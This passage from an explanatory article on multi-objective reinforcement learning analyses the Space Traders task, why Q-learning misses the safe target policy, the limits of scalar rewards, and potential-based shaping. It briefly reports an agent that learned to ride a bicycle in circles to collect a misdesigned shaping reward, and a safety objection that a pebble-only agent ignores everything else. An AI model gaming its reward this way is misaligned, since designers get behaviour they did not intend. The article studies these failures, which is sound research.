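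In ordinary Q-learning, a better way of continuing from B always raises the whole policy's average return. But when the average must meet a threshold, whether the agent can take a risky trip home depends on how much risk it took on the way out.

The failure doesn't depend on the particular threshold of 0.88 either. The same calculation gives the following results for other thresholds:

| Threshold for success | Best deterministic policy | Policy learned with exact values |
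|---|---|---|
| Below 0.7225 | TT | TT |
| 0.7225 to 0.765 | DT | DT |
| 0.765 to 0.85 | TI | IT |
| 0.85 to 0.9 | DI | ID |
| 0.9 to 1 | II | II |

In both failing ranges, the agent ends up with the right two routes in the wrong order. It takes the risk on the way home instead of on the way out.

### Random rewards are less of a problem

Randomness alone doesn't cause this failure. Vamplew and colleagues also tested the algorithm on a problem where the rewards are random but the transitions are not. The first step always leads to the same state and gives a reward of (1, 0) or (3, 0) with equal probability. The agent then chooses one of five actions, and the episode ends. The first objective has a threshold of 4.4. The best deterministic policy under SER always takes an action that gives (2.5, 6), for an average total of (4.5, 6).

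The algorithm learned this policy in 19 of 20 runs. In the other run, the first reward happened to average 1.891 during training instead of 2. This brought the total for the best action to 4.391, just under the threshold, so the agent learned to take a different action.

The method works here because every episode reaches the second state. An average over the episodes that reach it is therefore an average over all episodes, as SER requires. In Space Traders, every episode reaches B only if the agent takes the indirect route there. The problem arises from combining SER and a non-linear utility with transitions that send different episodes to different states.

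### What the agents learned

Ding and colleagues carried out their twenty runs of 20,000 episodes on Space Traders, with a constant learning rate of 0.01 and less exploration as training went on. The final policies were:

| Final policy | Runs out of 20 | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| ID | 13 | (0.9, −19.9) |
| II | 4 | (1, −22) |
| IT | 2 | (0.85, −12) |
| DI (target) | 1 | (0.9, −14.5) |

The most common result is the one the hand calculation predicts. The policies ID and II are slower than necessary but still meet the safety requirement. The two runs that ended with IT are more serious, because that policy fails 15% of the time and the user asked for a failure rate below 12%.

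The original experiment by Vamplew and colleagues gave similar results, with 12 runs ending in ID, four in II, two in IT and one in DI, although these add up to only 19 of the 20 runs. They attribute the single success to chance and say it isn't reproducible.

Local decision-making can't explain why the runs differ, because it leads to ID every time if the values are exact. The differences come from noisy estimates. Because the learning rate α stays at 0.01, the estimates never settle. If the agent keeps trying a route home that succeeds with probability p, the estimated success rate fluctuates around p with a standard deviation of

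√( α p (1 − p) / (2 − α) )

For the direct route home, with p = 0.9 and α = 0.01, the standard deviation of the estimate is about 0.021. The threshold of 0.88 is only 0.02 below the true value, so the estimate will often be on the wrong side of it. Three failures in a row are enough to lower the estimate from 0.9 to 0.873. For teleportation, the standard deviation is about 0.025, and the threshold is 0.03 above the true value of 0.85.

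These errors can produce each of the unexpected policies. If the estimate for teleporting home rises above 0.88, the agent prefers teleportation at B and may finish with IT. If the estimate for the direct route home falls below 0.88, the agent switches to the indirect route home. If it then learns that a direct trip out has become acceptable, it arrives at DI, which is the right policy, but only because one of its estimates is wrong.

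Vamplew and colleagues examined one run in detail, and it shows why some errors last longer than others. At around 8,500 and 9,500 episodes, the estimate for teleporting home rose above the threshold. The agent began to teleport more often, and the resulting failures brought the estimate back down. At around 13,500 episodes, the estimate for the direct route home fell below the threshold. The agent then stopped using that route, so it had few chances to correct the estimate. It also rarely tried the direct outbound route, and the run ended with II. The researchers had reduced exploration further than usual in this run to make the effect easier to see.

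So an estimate that is too high tends to correct itself, while one that is too low can persist until the end of training. More exploration late in training would help correct low estimates, but the estimates would still fluctuate.

Noise at B can also disturb the values at A. If the agent's preferred route home keeps switching between direct and teleport, the value of the indirect route out moves back and forth between (0.9, −19.9) and (0.85, −12). The midpoint, (0.875, −15.95), is below the threshold and isn't the return of any deterministic policy. Ding and colleagues warn that this blending, known as value interference, can slow learning or prevent the agent from reaching the best policy. They also expect noise to be worse in agents that use neural networks, because the networks add approximation errors. The Space Traders agent uses a table, so all the noise comes from the chance outcomes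 of the trips.

### Telling the two faults apart

To separate the effects of noise from those of local decision-making, Ding and colleagues trained the agent another twenty times, lowering the learning rate steadily from 0.01 to zero and keeping all other settings the same. Because the learning rate is low late in training, a short run of good or bad luck then has little effect.

| Learning rate | DI (target) | ID | II | IT |
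|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 0.01 | 1 | 13 | 4 | 2 |
| Falling to zero | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

All twenty runs now ended with ID. In the run that the researchers plotted, the agent stopped changing its policy after about 15,000 episodes.

The change made the agent find DI slightly less often, but it shows which fault causes which symptom. Noise differs from run to run, so different runs end with different policies, and this variation disappears when the learning rate falls. Local decision-making is part of how the agent chooses actions, so it leads every run to the same wrong policy, and better estimates make that outcome more reliable.

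Ding and colleagues ran the opposite test, which removes local decision-making but keeps the noise. Their agent picks one of the nine policies before each trip and follows it to the end. It learns one value for each complete policy, so its choice of route at B takes into account the ships that failed to arrive. With a constant learning rate, the agent still finished with the wrong policy in several runs.

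In one of those runs, the agent preferred DI most of the time but finished with TI. Shortly before 10,000 episodes, and again at around 18,000, a series of lucky trips pushed the estimated success rate of DD above 0.88, although its true rate is 0.81. Since this agent compares complete policies, only errors in the estimates can explain these switches. With a falling learning rate, it nearly always found the best policy. In *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making*, an honours thesis on which the later paper builds, Ding (2022) explains that this kind of agent revealed the problem with noise. Ding then tried the falling learning rate on the other methods.

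A falling learning rate is therefore a useful test, but its results can mislead. Twenty runs that all reach the same policy would normally look like a success, and a designer who hadn't calculated the returns of all nine policies might well accept ID. Calculating every return is rarely possible in a larger problem, since three actions in each of 20 states already give about 3.5 billion deterministic policies.

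A designer could instead make small changes to the learned policy and simulate the results, but changing one action at a time wouldn't reveal a better policy in Space Traders. Starting from ID, a different route out gives DD or TD, both of which miss the threshold. A different route home gives II, which is slower, or IT, which misses the threshold. The designer would have to change both routes at once to find DI, which is just as safe as ID and 5.4 units faster.

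## Whether any fixed reward can express the target policy

Multi-objective Q-learning misses DI even when all its estimates are exact. A designer could instead replace the reward vector with a single number at each step, since ordinary Q-learning converges to the best policy under well-understood conditions. The designer would then need a fixed reward that depends only on the current step and makes DI score highest. The Space Traders calculations below are original and use the average returns that Vamplew and colleagues give for the nine policies.

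### Two rewards for Space Traders

The obvious candidate is a weighted sum. Suppose a successful delivery is worth w units of time, so a policy's score is w times its success rate, minus its average time. Three of the policies then score:

- DI: 0.9w − 14.5
- TI: 0.85w − 8.5
- II: w − 22

DI beats TI only if 0.05w > 6, which means w > 120. It beats II only if 0.1w < 7.5, which means w < 75, so no value of w makes DI score higher than both. DI comes closest at w = 90, where it scores 66.5 and the other two score 68. As w increases, the highest-scoring policy switches from TI, which fails 15% of the time, directly to II, the slowest of the nine.

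A different reward works. It gives 0 for the direct route out and the indirect route home, and −1 for every other action. DI scores 0 and every other policy scores less, so DI is the only optimal policy, and ordinary Q-learning would find it easily.

But the designer had to know that DI was the answer in order to write this reward, and could just as well have programmed the ship to fly DI. The reward also ranks the other policies badly:

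| Policy | Success rate | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DI | 0.9 | 0 |
| DD | 0.81 | −0.9 |
| DT | 0.765 | −0.9 |
| II | 1 | −1 |
| TI | 0.85 | −1 |
| TD | 0.765 | −1.85 |
| TT | 0.7225 | −1.85 |
| ID | 0.9 | −2 |
| IT | 0.85 | −2 |

The score only counts departures from DI, so DD and DT share second place although both miss the 88% threshold, while ID meets it and ties for last. This hardly matters in a problem with two decisions, because the agent will find the top policy. In a large problem, training often stops short of the best policy, and the ranking of the others then affects which one the designer gets.

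### Teaching a policy that is already known

The same trick works in any Markov decision process. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, show that a reward of 0 for the wanted actions and −1 for the rest can make any deterministic policy optimal, as long as the policy depends only on the state. They also show that no reward can make a randomised policy the only optimal one, because if two actions are both optimal in a state, so is every way of randomising between them. Their example is playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. In Space Traders, the random mixture of TI and II that outperforms DI on both objectives is optimal at w = 90, but so are TI and II on their own.

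*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes a deterministic policy that no reward can single out from a rival policy. This seems to contradict the first result, but the two policies differ only in a state the agent never reaches. They behave identically, so the designer loses nothing by being unable to separate them.

Abel and colleagues also provide an algorithm that constructs a suitable reward. It calculates how often the target policy takes each action in each state, and does the same for every policy that differs from the target by one action. It then looks for the reward that gives the target the largest lead over these neighbours. This search is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. Checking the neighbours is enough because, with a single reward, a policy that no one-action change can improve is optimal.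 That isn't true of the threshold utility, under which ID scores higher than all its neighbours but lower than DI.

One test of the algorithm used a grid of 11 cells with a goal and a fire, where the agent slipped sideways 35% of the time. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious near the fire. Over 50 runs, Q-learning quickly learned an acceptable policy from the constructed reward. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it came close but didn't match either policy exactly. So a reward built this way can also be easy to learn from, though the comparison favors the constructed reward because it was designed to produce the acceptable policies.

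Sometimes a designer knows the right policy but can't impose it. For example, a shipping company might be able to pay independent pilots bonuses but not give them orders. The company then wants the cheapest change to the existing reward that makes the known policy optimal. Finding that change is called policy teaching. For a single target policy, the constraints of Abel and colleagues still apply. If the cost is the total size of the changes, minimising it is another linear program.

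For example, suppose the pilots' existing reward is the weighted sum with w = 90, where DI trails TI and II by 1.5. A bonus of just over 1.5 for taking the direct route out makes DI the best policy, and no smaller total change will do. To see why, let d, i and t be the changes to the rewards for the direct, indirect and teleport routes out, and let h be the change for the indirect route home. DI overtakes II and TI only if:

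- d − i − 0.1h > 1.5
- d − t + 0.05h > 1.5

Adding a third of the first line to two thirds of the second cancels h and leaves d − i/3 − 2t/3 > 1.5. The absolute values of d, i and t must therefore add up to more than 1.5.

The cheapest bonus, 1.6, leaves little room for error. DI scores 68.1 and the two alternatives score 68, so a pilot could end up with TI if the estimates are slightly off. Raising the bonus to 10 widens DI's lead to 3.15, but the runner-up is then DT, which fails almost a quarter of the time. The company has to weigh the cost of the bonus against what happens when learning is imperfect.

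Other versions of the problem are harder. Abel and colleagues prove that constructing a reward is NP-hard when only finitely many reward values are allowed, so probably no algorithm solves every case efficiently. Their theorem doesn't consider what the reward costs. The difficulty must come from tasks that involve several policies at once, because the values 0 and −1 are enough for a single target. A company that would accept any of several policies could solve one linear program for each and keep the cheapest result, but the number of policies can grow exponentially with the number of states.

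### Matching a whole ranking

Skalse and Abate consider the question of making a single policy optimal rather trivial. They argue that in complex environments, such as robotics, training rarely finds the best policy, so a reward should also rank the imperfect ones correctly. They therefore ask when one reward can rank all policies, including randomised ones, in the order the designer wants.

Their main theorem covers rankings of policies based on the average returns for several objectives. If any fixed single reward reproduces such a ranking, then some weighted sum of the objectives' rewards does too. A single reward therefore can't express a non-linear trade-off under SER unless that trade-off ranks policies in the same order as a weighted sum.

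The proof treats a policy as a list of numbers:

1. For each state and action, record how often the policy takes that action in that state on average, with later steps discounted. The policy's return under any reward is the sum of these frequencies multiplied by the rewards, so it is a linear function of the list.
2. Suppose some single reward R matches the designer's ranking. The ranking depends only on the objectives' average returns, so two policies with equal returns on every objective are tied. R must give them the same score.
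3. Now take a policy that tries every action in every state. Its frequencies can shift slightly in any direction that the transition probabilities allow, and the new list still belongs to some policy. If such a shift leaves every objective's return unchanged, step 2 implies that it also leaves the score under R unchanged. Because all these functions are linear, the same holds for larger shifts.
4. The score under R therefore changes only when at least one objective's return changes. By a standard result in linear algebra, the score must be a weighted sum of those returns, possibly plus a constant.

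The published proof starts from an arbitrary policy and relies on a lemma that the lists form an open set. An open set contains no points on its edge, but the lists of deterministic policies do lie on the edge, so the lemma can't be right as stated. The proof works if it starts instead from a policy that has some chance of taking every action in every state.

Skalse and Abate compare their theorem to one the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Harsanyi showed that a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities if the group and its members all maximise expected utility and the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are.

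One of their corollaries covers a constrained objective nearly the same as the threshold utility. This objective maximises the second return among policies that reach a minimum on the first, and ranks the rest by the first return. No single reward can express this ranking unless the two objectives rank all policies the same way, no policy exceeds the minimum, or every policy meets it. None of these exceptions applies to Space Traders, where success rates run from 72% to 100% and the safest policy is also the slowest. The version with a score of −∞ ties all the policies that miss the threshold. No useful weights do that either, because TI and TT tie only when w is about 67, and TI and DT only when w is about 35.

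The weight-fitting procedure in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* discards any weights that conflict with people's answers. If a user with the 88% threshold compared policies in Space Traders and honestly answered that DI is better than TI and that DI is better than II, no weights would remain.

The framework's defence of linear rewards cites an argument that designers can put non-linearities into the terms they add up. This works for, say, a non-linear effect of speed, which the designer can calculate at each step. But it doesn't work for the share of deliveries that succeed over many episodes, which isn't a property of any one step.

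A related limit appears when developers learn a reward from people's comparisons of responses. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) considers pooled preferences that run in a circle, with the first response preferred to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. No single reward can fit all three comparisons, because the differences in reward around the circle must add up to zero, so they can't all be positive. The threshold utility ranks policies without any circles, but a fixed reward still can't reproduce it.

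### Weaker demands than a full ranking

A full ranking is a lot to ask. It covers infinitely many randomised policies, and a designer may not care about most of the comparisons. In Space Traders, however, only three comparisons between deterministic policies are enough to cause a conflict:

- DI should rank above II, because it is faster and still meets the threshold.
- DI should rank above DD, because DD misses the threshold.
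- ID should rank above DD for the same reason.

Under any fixed reward, switching from the direct to the indirect route out changes the agent's score by some amount k from the first leg, plus a tenth of the value of the trip home, because 10% more ships reach B. The total change must be negative if the agent takes the indirect route home, so that DI ranks above II, and positive if it takes the direct route home, so that ID ranks above DD. The direct route home must therefore be worth more than the indirect one. But DI can rank above DD only if the indirect route home is worth more, so these requirements conflict.

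So any reward that makes DI the only best policy must rank DD above ID. This result doesn't involve randomised policies.

The practical damage may still be small. Suppose the designer keeps 0 for DI's actions but sets penalties of −1 for going out by the indirect route, −5 for teleporting out, and −10 for going home by anything other than the indirect route. DI then scores 0, II −1, TI −5, DD and DT −9, and ID −11. The safest policy, II, now ranks second, and ID is the only policy that meets the threshold but ranks too low. Requiring a full ranking is therefore too strict a test of whether a reward is useful. However, the designer would need to know even more about the nine policies than before to design this improved reward.

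*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) builds on Abel and colleagues to argue that a reward's meaning is the preference between policies that it conveys. By that standard, the two sets of penalties express different goals, even though the same policy is best under both.

Abel and colleagues also study a case between a single target policy and a full ranking, in which the designer names a set of acceptable policies and the reward must separate them from the rest. In the stricter version, all acceptable policies must be equally optimal. In the looser version, each only has to score higher than every unacceptable policy.

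In Space Traders, the acceptable policies are II, ID and DI. A reward for successful deliveries alone satisfies the looser version, because these three succeed at least 90% of the time and the others at most 85%. The designer doesn't need to know the best policy to write this reward, but the agent would learn II and ignore speed. Adding a small time penalty wouldn't help, because the three policies rank above the other six only when w is above 228, and II is the best policy throughout that range.

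The stricter version is impossible here because if II and ID tie, the two routes home are equally good, so DD also ties with DI. Abel and colleagues use a problem with the same structure to show that the two versions differ.

Some sets of acceptable policies fail even the looser test. In one of the paper's examples, an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. No reward can rank all four acceptable policies above every policy that mixes directions.

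To see how common such failures are, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions. They tested 200 sets for each setting. In nearly every setting, there were some sets that no reward could express. Rewards could express more of the sets under the looser version. The share of expressible sets fell as the acceptable policies became less alike, which makes sense because a reward can't easily favour very different policies without also favouring mixtures of them. Random sets may not resemble what designers want, so these shares don't show how often the problem arises in practice.

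### The preferences that a single reward requires

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, approach the question from the designer's preferences. The reward hypothesis, proposed by Richard Sutton, is the idea that maximising the expected sum of a single reward can capture every goal. Bowling and colleagues prove that this holds exactly when the designer's preferences satisfy five conditions. The preferences apply to lotteries over histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions:

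- **Completeness:** the designer prefers one of any two lotteries or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** the preferences never run in a circle.
- **Independence:** mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in equal proportions, doesn't change which is better.
- **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Temporal indifference:** adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the gap in value between them by a factor that depends only on that step.

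The first four are John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's conditions for expected utility. Bowling and colleagues add the fifth, which ensures that the reward depends only on the latest step. The factor acts as the discount and may vary from step to step.

They give a small example in which a constrained objective violates independence and continuity. The threshold utility does the same in Space Traders. A user with the 88% threshold prefers II to TI, because TI isn't safe enough. If half of the trips in each option are replaced with II, the first option is still II, while the second becomes an even mixture of TI and II that succeeds 92.5% of the time and takes 15.25 units instead of 22. The user now prefers the second option, and this reversal violates independence.

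The user's preferences violate continuity. The user prefers DI to II and II to TI, but no mixture of DI and TI is exactly as good as II. If the ship flies DI on 60% of trips or fewer, the mixture misses the threshold and is worse than II. If it flies DI on more than 60% of trips, the mixture meets the threshold and is better than II because it is much faster.

These violations don't make the user irrational. A company that promises its customers an 88% success rate cares about its trips as a group, so whether one more risky trip is acceptable depends on the others. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes a similar point about other goals. Completeness rules out values that a person can't compare, and independence rules out some kinds of caution about risk.

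Whether memory helps depends on which condition fails. If only the fifth fails, the designer can still use a single reward that depends on the whole history, equal to the change in utility at each step. ESR with a finite utility function fails only the fifth condition because it scores each episode separately, so an augmented state is enough.

Without an augmented state, rewards are severely limited in what they can express, even for one objective. Skalse and Abate consider a person who prefers a certain $900,000 to a 50% chance of $2,000,000. They prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, no new reward can make the return reflect this kind of caution across all possible sequences of states and actions.

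The threshold utility under SER also violates independence and continuity, so even a reward based on the whole history can't match it for every mixture of policies. Memory helps if only the nine deterministic policies matter. If the state at B recorded how the ship got there, the designer could set a separate reward for every pair of routes and rank the policies in any order, but someone would have to work out that order first. Skalse and Abate raise the same objection about tree-shaped environments, where a reward can express any transformation of the return, but only if the designer understands the environment in detail.

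Vector rewards with a minimum for each entry are more flexible. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) shows that they can pick out any set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases. In Space Traders, requiring a success rate above 88% and an average time below 15 units leaves DI as the only acceptable deterministic policy. This takes less prior knowledge than the reward of 0 and −1, since the designer only has to guess a time limit between 14.5 and 19.9. The learning algorithm still has to find a policy that meets both limits.

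### Is a single reward enough?

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) began a wider dispute about single rewards with *Reward is enough*. They propose that maximising reward is enough to produce the abilities researchers associate with intelligence, including perception, language and social skills. In one of their examples, an agent earns a reward of 1 for every round pebble it collects. They suggest that in a rich enough world, it might learn to understand tides, use vehicles and persuade people to help.

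"Reward is Enough" accepts that agents can have several objectives, but argues that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of them, as well as attitudes to risk. It describes multi-objective learning as a specialised approach that usually doesn't generalise.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that vector rewards are the general case, because a single reward is a vector with one entry. They point out that weighted sums miss some good trade-offs and that animals have separate drives, such as hunger and pain, whose relative importance changes with the situation. An agent that learns about each objective separately can also adapt quickly when its priorities change. They also object to the pebble example on safety grounds, because an agent rewarded only for pebbles has no reason to take anything else into account.

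The two sides are partly arguing about different claims. If "enough" means only that some reward makes a given behaviour optimal, the reward of 0 and −1 shows that Silver and colleagues are right, at least for deterministic behaviour that depends on the state. But the same construction works for any such behaviour, intelligent or not, so this version of the claim is too weak to be interesting. The examples from biology don't refute it. Vamplew and colleagues accept that evolution had a single objective, reproduction, and produced animals with many drives. They also accept that an agent with one reward could in theory develop several internal ones, although they think it more practical to build them in.

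The theorem of Skalse and Abate shows that, for rankings based on average returns, a single reward can represent only weighted combinations of the objectives. This supports Vamplew and colleagues if "enough" means that a designer can turn any reasonable trade-off into a single reward. The claim by Silver and colleagues about risk also needs a qualification, because in general it holds only if the state records past rewards.

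But Vamplew and colleagues overstate their case when they write that multi-objective methods can "directly optimise any desired measure of utility". Space Traders, which three of them published the year before, is a counterexample. A vector reward lets the designer state the threshold correctly, but the learner may still fail to act on it.

Their most useful argument for a designer is that one can describe a squirrel as maximising a single reward for survival, but that description doesn't help anyone build a reward that would make another agent behave like a squirrel. In Space Traders, the designer can write down the two objectives and the 88% threshold without knowing the best policy. But to write a single reward that selects DI, the designer first has to work out that it must favour the direct route out and the indirect route home.

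## Adding reward information about the chance of failure

A designer can also keep the two objectives and the 88% requirement, and change only the timing of the agent's reward for success. Ding and colleagues tried this on Space Traders. They reason that the transition probabilities are part of the environment, but a person usually chooses the rewards, so it makes sense to adjust the rewards before rewriting the algorithm.

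### The redesigned reward

In the original task, the success reward is 0 both when a ship is lost on the way to B and when it arrives there safely. In the redesign, the success reward is −1 whenever a leg fails, 0 for reaching B and 1 for getting home. The time rewards stay the same.

| Leg | Route | Success reward if the leg succeeds | Success reward if it fails | Average reward (success, time) |
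|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | Indirect | 0 | – | (0, −12) |
| A to B | Direct | 0 | −1 | (−0.1, −5.5) |
| A to B | Teleport | 0 | −1 | (−0.15, 0) |
| B to A | Indirect | 1 | – | (1, −10) |
| B to A | Direct | 1 | −1 | (0.8, −7.9) |
| B to A | Teleport | 1 | −1 | (0.7, 0) |

Every episode now ends with a total of 1 or −1 on the success objective, so a policy that succeeds with probability p averages p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. The threshold must be rescaled the same way, from 0.88 to 2 × 0.88 − 1 = 0.76. Since 2p − 1 rises with p, the same policies meet the threshold as before, and the threshold utility ranks all policies in the same order. DI now has an average return of (0.8, −14.5) and is still the fastest deterministic policy that is safe enough.

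For this redesign, the designer only has to know which outcomes count as failures, and doesn't need the transition probabilities or the returns of the nine policies. To write the single reward of 0 and −1 that singles out DI, the designer had to know already that DI was the policy to teach.

With the redesigned reward, a failure on the way out shows up immediately in the average reward for leaving A by that route, rather than only as a missing 1 at the end of the trip.

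### Tracing the learner again

Suppose again that every value in the agent's table is exactly right. The accumulated expected reward at B is now (0, −12) after the indirect route, (−0.1, −5.5) after the direct route and (−0.15, 0) after teleportation, which gives these totals:

| Route taken to B | Indirect home | Direct home | Teleport home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | (1, −22) | (0.8, −19.9) | (0.7, −12) |
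| Direct | (0.9, −15.5) | (0.7, −13.4) | (0.6, −5.5) |
| Teleport | (0.85, −10) | (0.65, −7.9) | (0.55, 0) |

After an indirect trip out, the agent still goes home by the direct route, because that route scores 0.8, above the threshold of 0.76. After a direct trip out, the direct route home scores only 0.7 and the indirect route scores 0.9, so the agent goes home by the indirect route. It does the same after teleporting.

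With those choices fixed, the three routes at A have these values:

- Indirect: (0.8, −19.9)
- Direct: (0.8, −14.5)
- Teleport: (0.7, −8.5)

The indirect and direct routes both clear the threshold, and the direct one is faster, so the agent ends up with DI.

The penalty makes a difference at B, where the agent would otherwise ignore the ships that never arrived. Ding and colleagues say they wanted to give the agent more information at A about the risk of each route, but the agent's values at A already reflected that risk because they average over every ship that sets out. They also place the effect at B in their own explanation of the result, which depends on the −0.1.

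The correction is only partial. The agent gives DI a total of 0.9 when it is at B, but DI's true score is 0.8. The agent subtracts 0.1 for the lost ships and then adds the full value of the trip home, although only 90% of ships get to make that trip. If p₂ is the chance of success on the way home, the agent accepts a route after a direct trip out when

−0.1 + (2p₂ − 1) > 0.76,

which means p₂ > 0.93. The real requirement is p₂ > 0.978. The redesign works in Space Traders because none of the three routes home has a success rate between those two figures.

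The size of the penalty hardly matters here. With a penalty of c for failure, a policy's score is p(1 + c) − c, and the threshold becomes 0.88(1 + c) − c. After a direct trip out, the agent then accepts a route home only if

p₂ > 0.88 + 0.1c / (1 + c).

The direct route home succeeds 90% of the time, so any penalty above 0.25 rules it out and leads the agent to DI. A larger penalty brings the agent's requirement closer to the real one. A penalty of c = 1 closes about half of the gap between 0.88 and 0.978.

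### What the agents learned

Ding and colleagues trained the same multi-objective Q-learning algorithm on the redesigned task, with the same settings as before and twenty runs for each learning rate. Their results, next to those for the original reward, were:

| Final policy | Original reward, constant rate | Redesign, constant rate | Original reward, falling rate | Redesign, falling rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
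| DI (target) | 1 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| ID | 13 | 5 | 20 | 0 |
| II | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| IT | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| TI | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| DD | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With a falling learning rate, all 20 runs found the target policy. In the plotted run, the agent settled on DI after about 16,000 of the 20,000 episodes. Since noise has little effect late in these runs, the increase from 0 to 20 successful runs is good evidence that the redesign removes the effect of local decision-making in this task.

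With a constant learning rate, only half of the runs ended with DI. That is still far more than one in twenty, and the difference is too large to explain by chance. But the redesign doesn't reduce the effect of noise. The success rewards now range from −1 to 1, so the estimates fluctuate twice as much, and the distances to the threshold have also doubled. For the direct route home, the true score of 0.8 is 0.04 above the threshold, and the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.042, so after an indirect trip out, the agent is as likely to misjudge that route as it was under the original reward.

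The agent now depends on one more noisy estimate, that of the average success reward for leaving A by the direct route. The true value is −0.1. If the other values are exact, the agent makes the right choice at B as long as this estimate is below −0.04, so it only has to estimate that more than 4% of ships are lost.

Four of the 20 runs finished with a policy that misses the safety requirement (TI, IT or DD), compared with two under the original reward. That difference could easily be chance, but a designer who keeps a constant learning rate still can't count on the redesign to make the result safer. The worst result was the single run that ended with DD, which loses 19% of its shipments. The agent can end up with DD if lucky trips make the direct route home look safe enough at B while its value for the direct route out still reflects earlier, safer trips home.

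### Hints that leave the ranking alone

The redesign changes the rewards without changing which policy is best. A general method for doing this grew out of failures with simpler hints. Klassen (2016), in slides also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes an experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point.

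A toy version in the slides shows why. A cyclist moves along a row of positions. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. Suppose the designer adds 3 for every step towards the goal. A step forward then gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so the cyclist gains 1 by stepping forward and back, and can repeat this forever. If the designer also subtracts 3 for every step back, the round trip gives −2, as it did before the designer changed the rewards.

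Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, turned this repair into a rule. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following reward for a move from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential-based shaping. It adds reward when the agent moves to a state with a higher potential and, if there is no discounting, subtracts the same amount when the agent moves back.

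The proof that this preserves the ranking of policies is short:

1. Consider an episode that visits the states s₀, s₁ and so on up to s_H. The discounted sum of its shaping rewards is Σ γᵗ[γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)], where t runs from 0 to H − 1.
2. Each state between the first and the last appears twice in this sum, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two terms cancel. What remains is γᴴΦ(s_H) − Φ(s₀).
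3. If every state in which an episode can end has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains.
4. This amount depends on where the episode starts but not on what the agent does. Shaping therefore changes the average return of every policy by the same constant, and the ranking stays the same.

For a task that never ends, the last term shrinks to nothing because of the discounting, provided that the potentials are bounded.

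Klassen points out that the shift applies to every policy, not only the best one. A policy that is nearly optimal under the shaped reward is therefore nearly optimal under the original reward, and it falls short of the optimum by the same amount under both.

Ng, Harada and Russell also prove the converse, that potential-based shaping is the only change to the reward, apart from rescaling it by a positive factor, that is safe in every environment. Unless the designer knows more about the environment, any other added reward could make a worse policy optimal.

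A good potential is usually a rough estimate of how much reward the agent can still earn from each state. In one test problem, the agent crosses a grid where each move goes the intended way 80% of the time and every step gives a reward of −1. The potential is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, which estimates the total reward for the rest of the trip. A bad estimate slows learning but doesn't change which policy is best.

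Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that an ordinary Q-learner with shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped one whose initial table has Φ(s) added to every entry for state s. For such a learner, shaping is therefore equivalent to changing its initial estimates. This can save a lot of time, but the effect fades as the agent gains experience.

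### Shaping with several objectives

*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mannion, Devlin and colleagues, 2017) extends the result to reward vectors. Each objective c gets its own potential Φ_c, and the argument above applies to each objective separately, so every policy's average return on objective c shifts by −Φ_c(s₀). Because every policy's return vector shifts by the same amount, each policy still dominates the same others, and the Pareto front contains the same policies.

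In tasks that end, if the final states have different potentials, the leftover term γᴴΦ_c(s_H) depends on where the policy tends to finish, and this can change which policies dominate others. One remedy is to set the potential of all final states to zero. The other is to add a last move into an extra state with zero potential, which subtracts the agent's remaining potential.

Their theorem is about dominance, so a designer who uses a threshold also has to shift it by the same amount as the returns. If shaping lowers every policy's score by 1, the designer has to lower the threshold by 1 too, or the utility function will rank the policies differently.

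Mannion and colleagues tested shaping on Deep Sea Treasure, a standard test problem in which a submarine searches a grid for ten treasures. The more valuable treasures take longer to reach, so the Pareto front has ten policies, one per treasure. The agent used ordinary Q-learning on a weighted sum of treasure and time, with 100 weight settings. They compared no shaping, a helpful potential that led the submarine towards the valuable treasures, and an unhelpful one that led it to an empty corner.

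All three versions ended with the same two policies, the ones for the nearest treasure and the most valuable one. The helpful potential sped up learning and the unhelpful one slowed it. With the helpful potential, the agent also sampled more of the other eight policies early in training, but it had abandoned them by the end. Weighted sums can't select those eight policies, and shaping didn't change that. When the researchers altered the treasure values so that weighted sums could select all ten policies, the agent found all ten in every version.

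*Analysing the Effects of Reward Shaping in Multi-Objective Stochastic Games*, by Mannion, Duggan and Howley, discusses tasks in which several agents learn side by side. In these tasks, shaping is guaranteed to leave the set of stable outcomes unchanged, but it can change which of them the agents reach, for better or worse. An outcome is stable if no agent can improve on it by changing its own policy alone.

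### The redesign as a shaping reward

The Space Traders redesign turns out to be potential-based shaping, combined with a doubling of the original reward. The following derivation is original. Space Traders uses no discounting, so γ = 1. Give the states at A (before departure) and B a potential of 1, and give every end state a potential of 0, including the safe return home. Then the new success reward is twice the old one plus F:

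| Move | Twice the old reward | Shaping reward F | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 |
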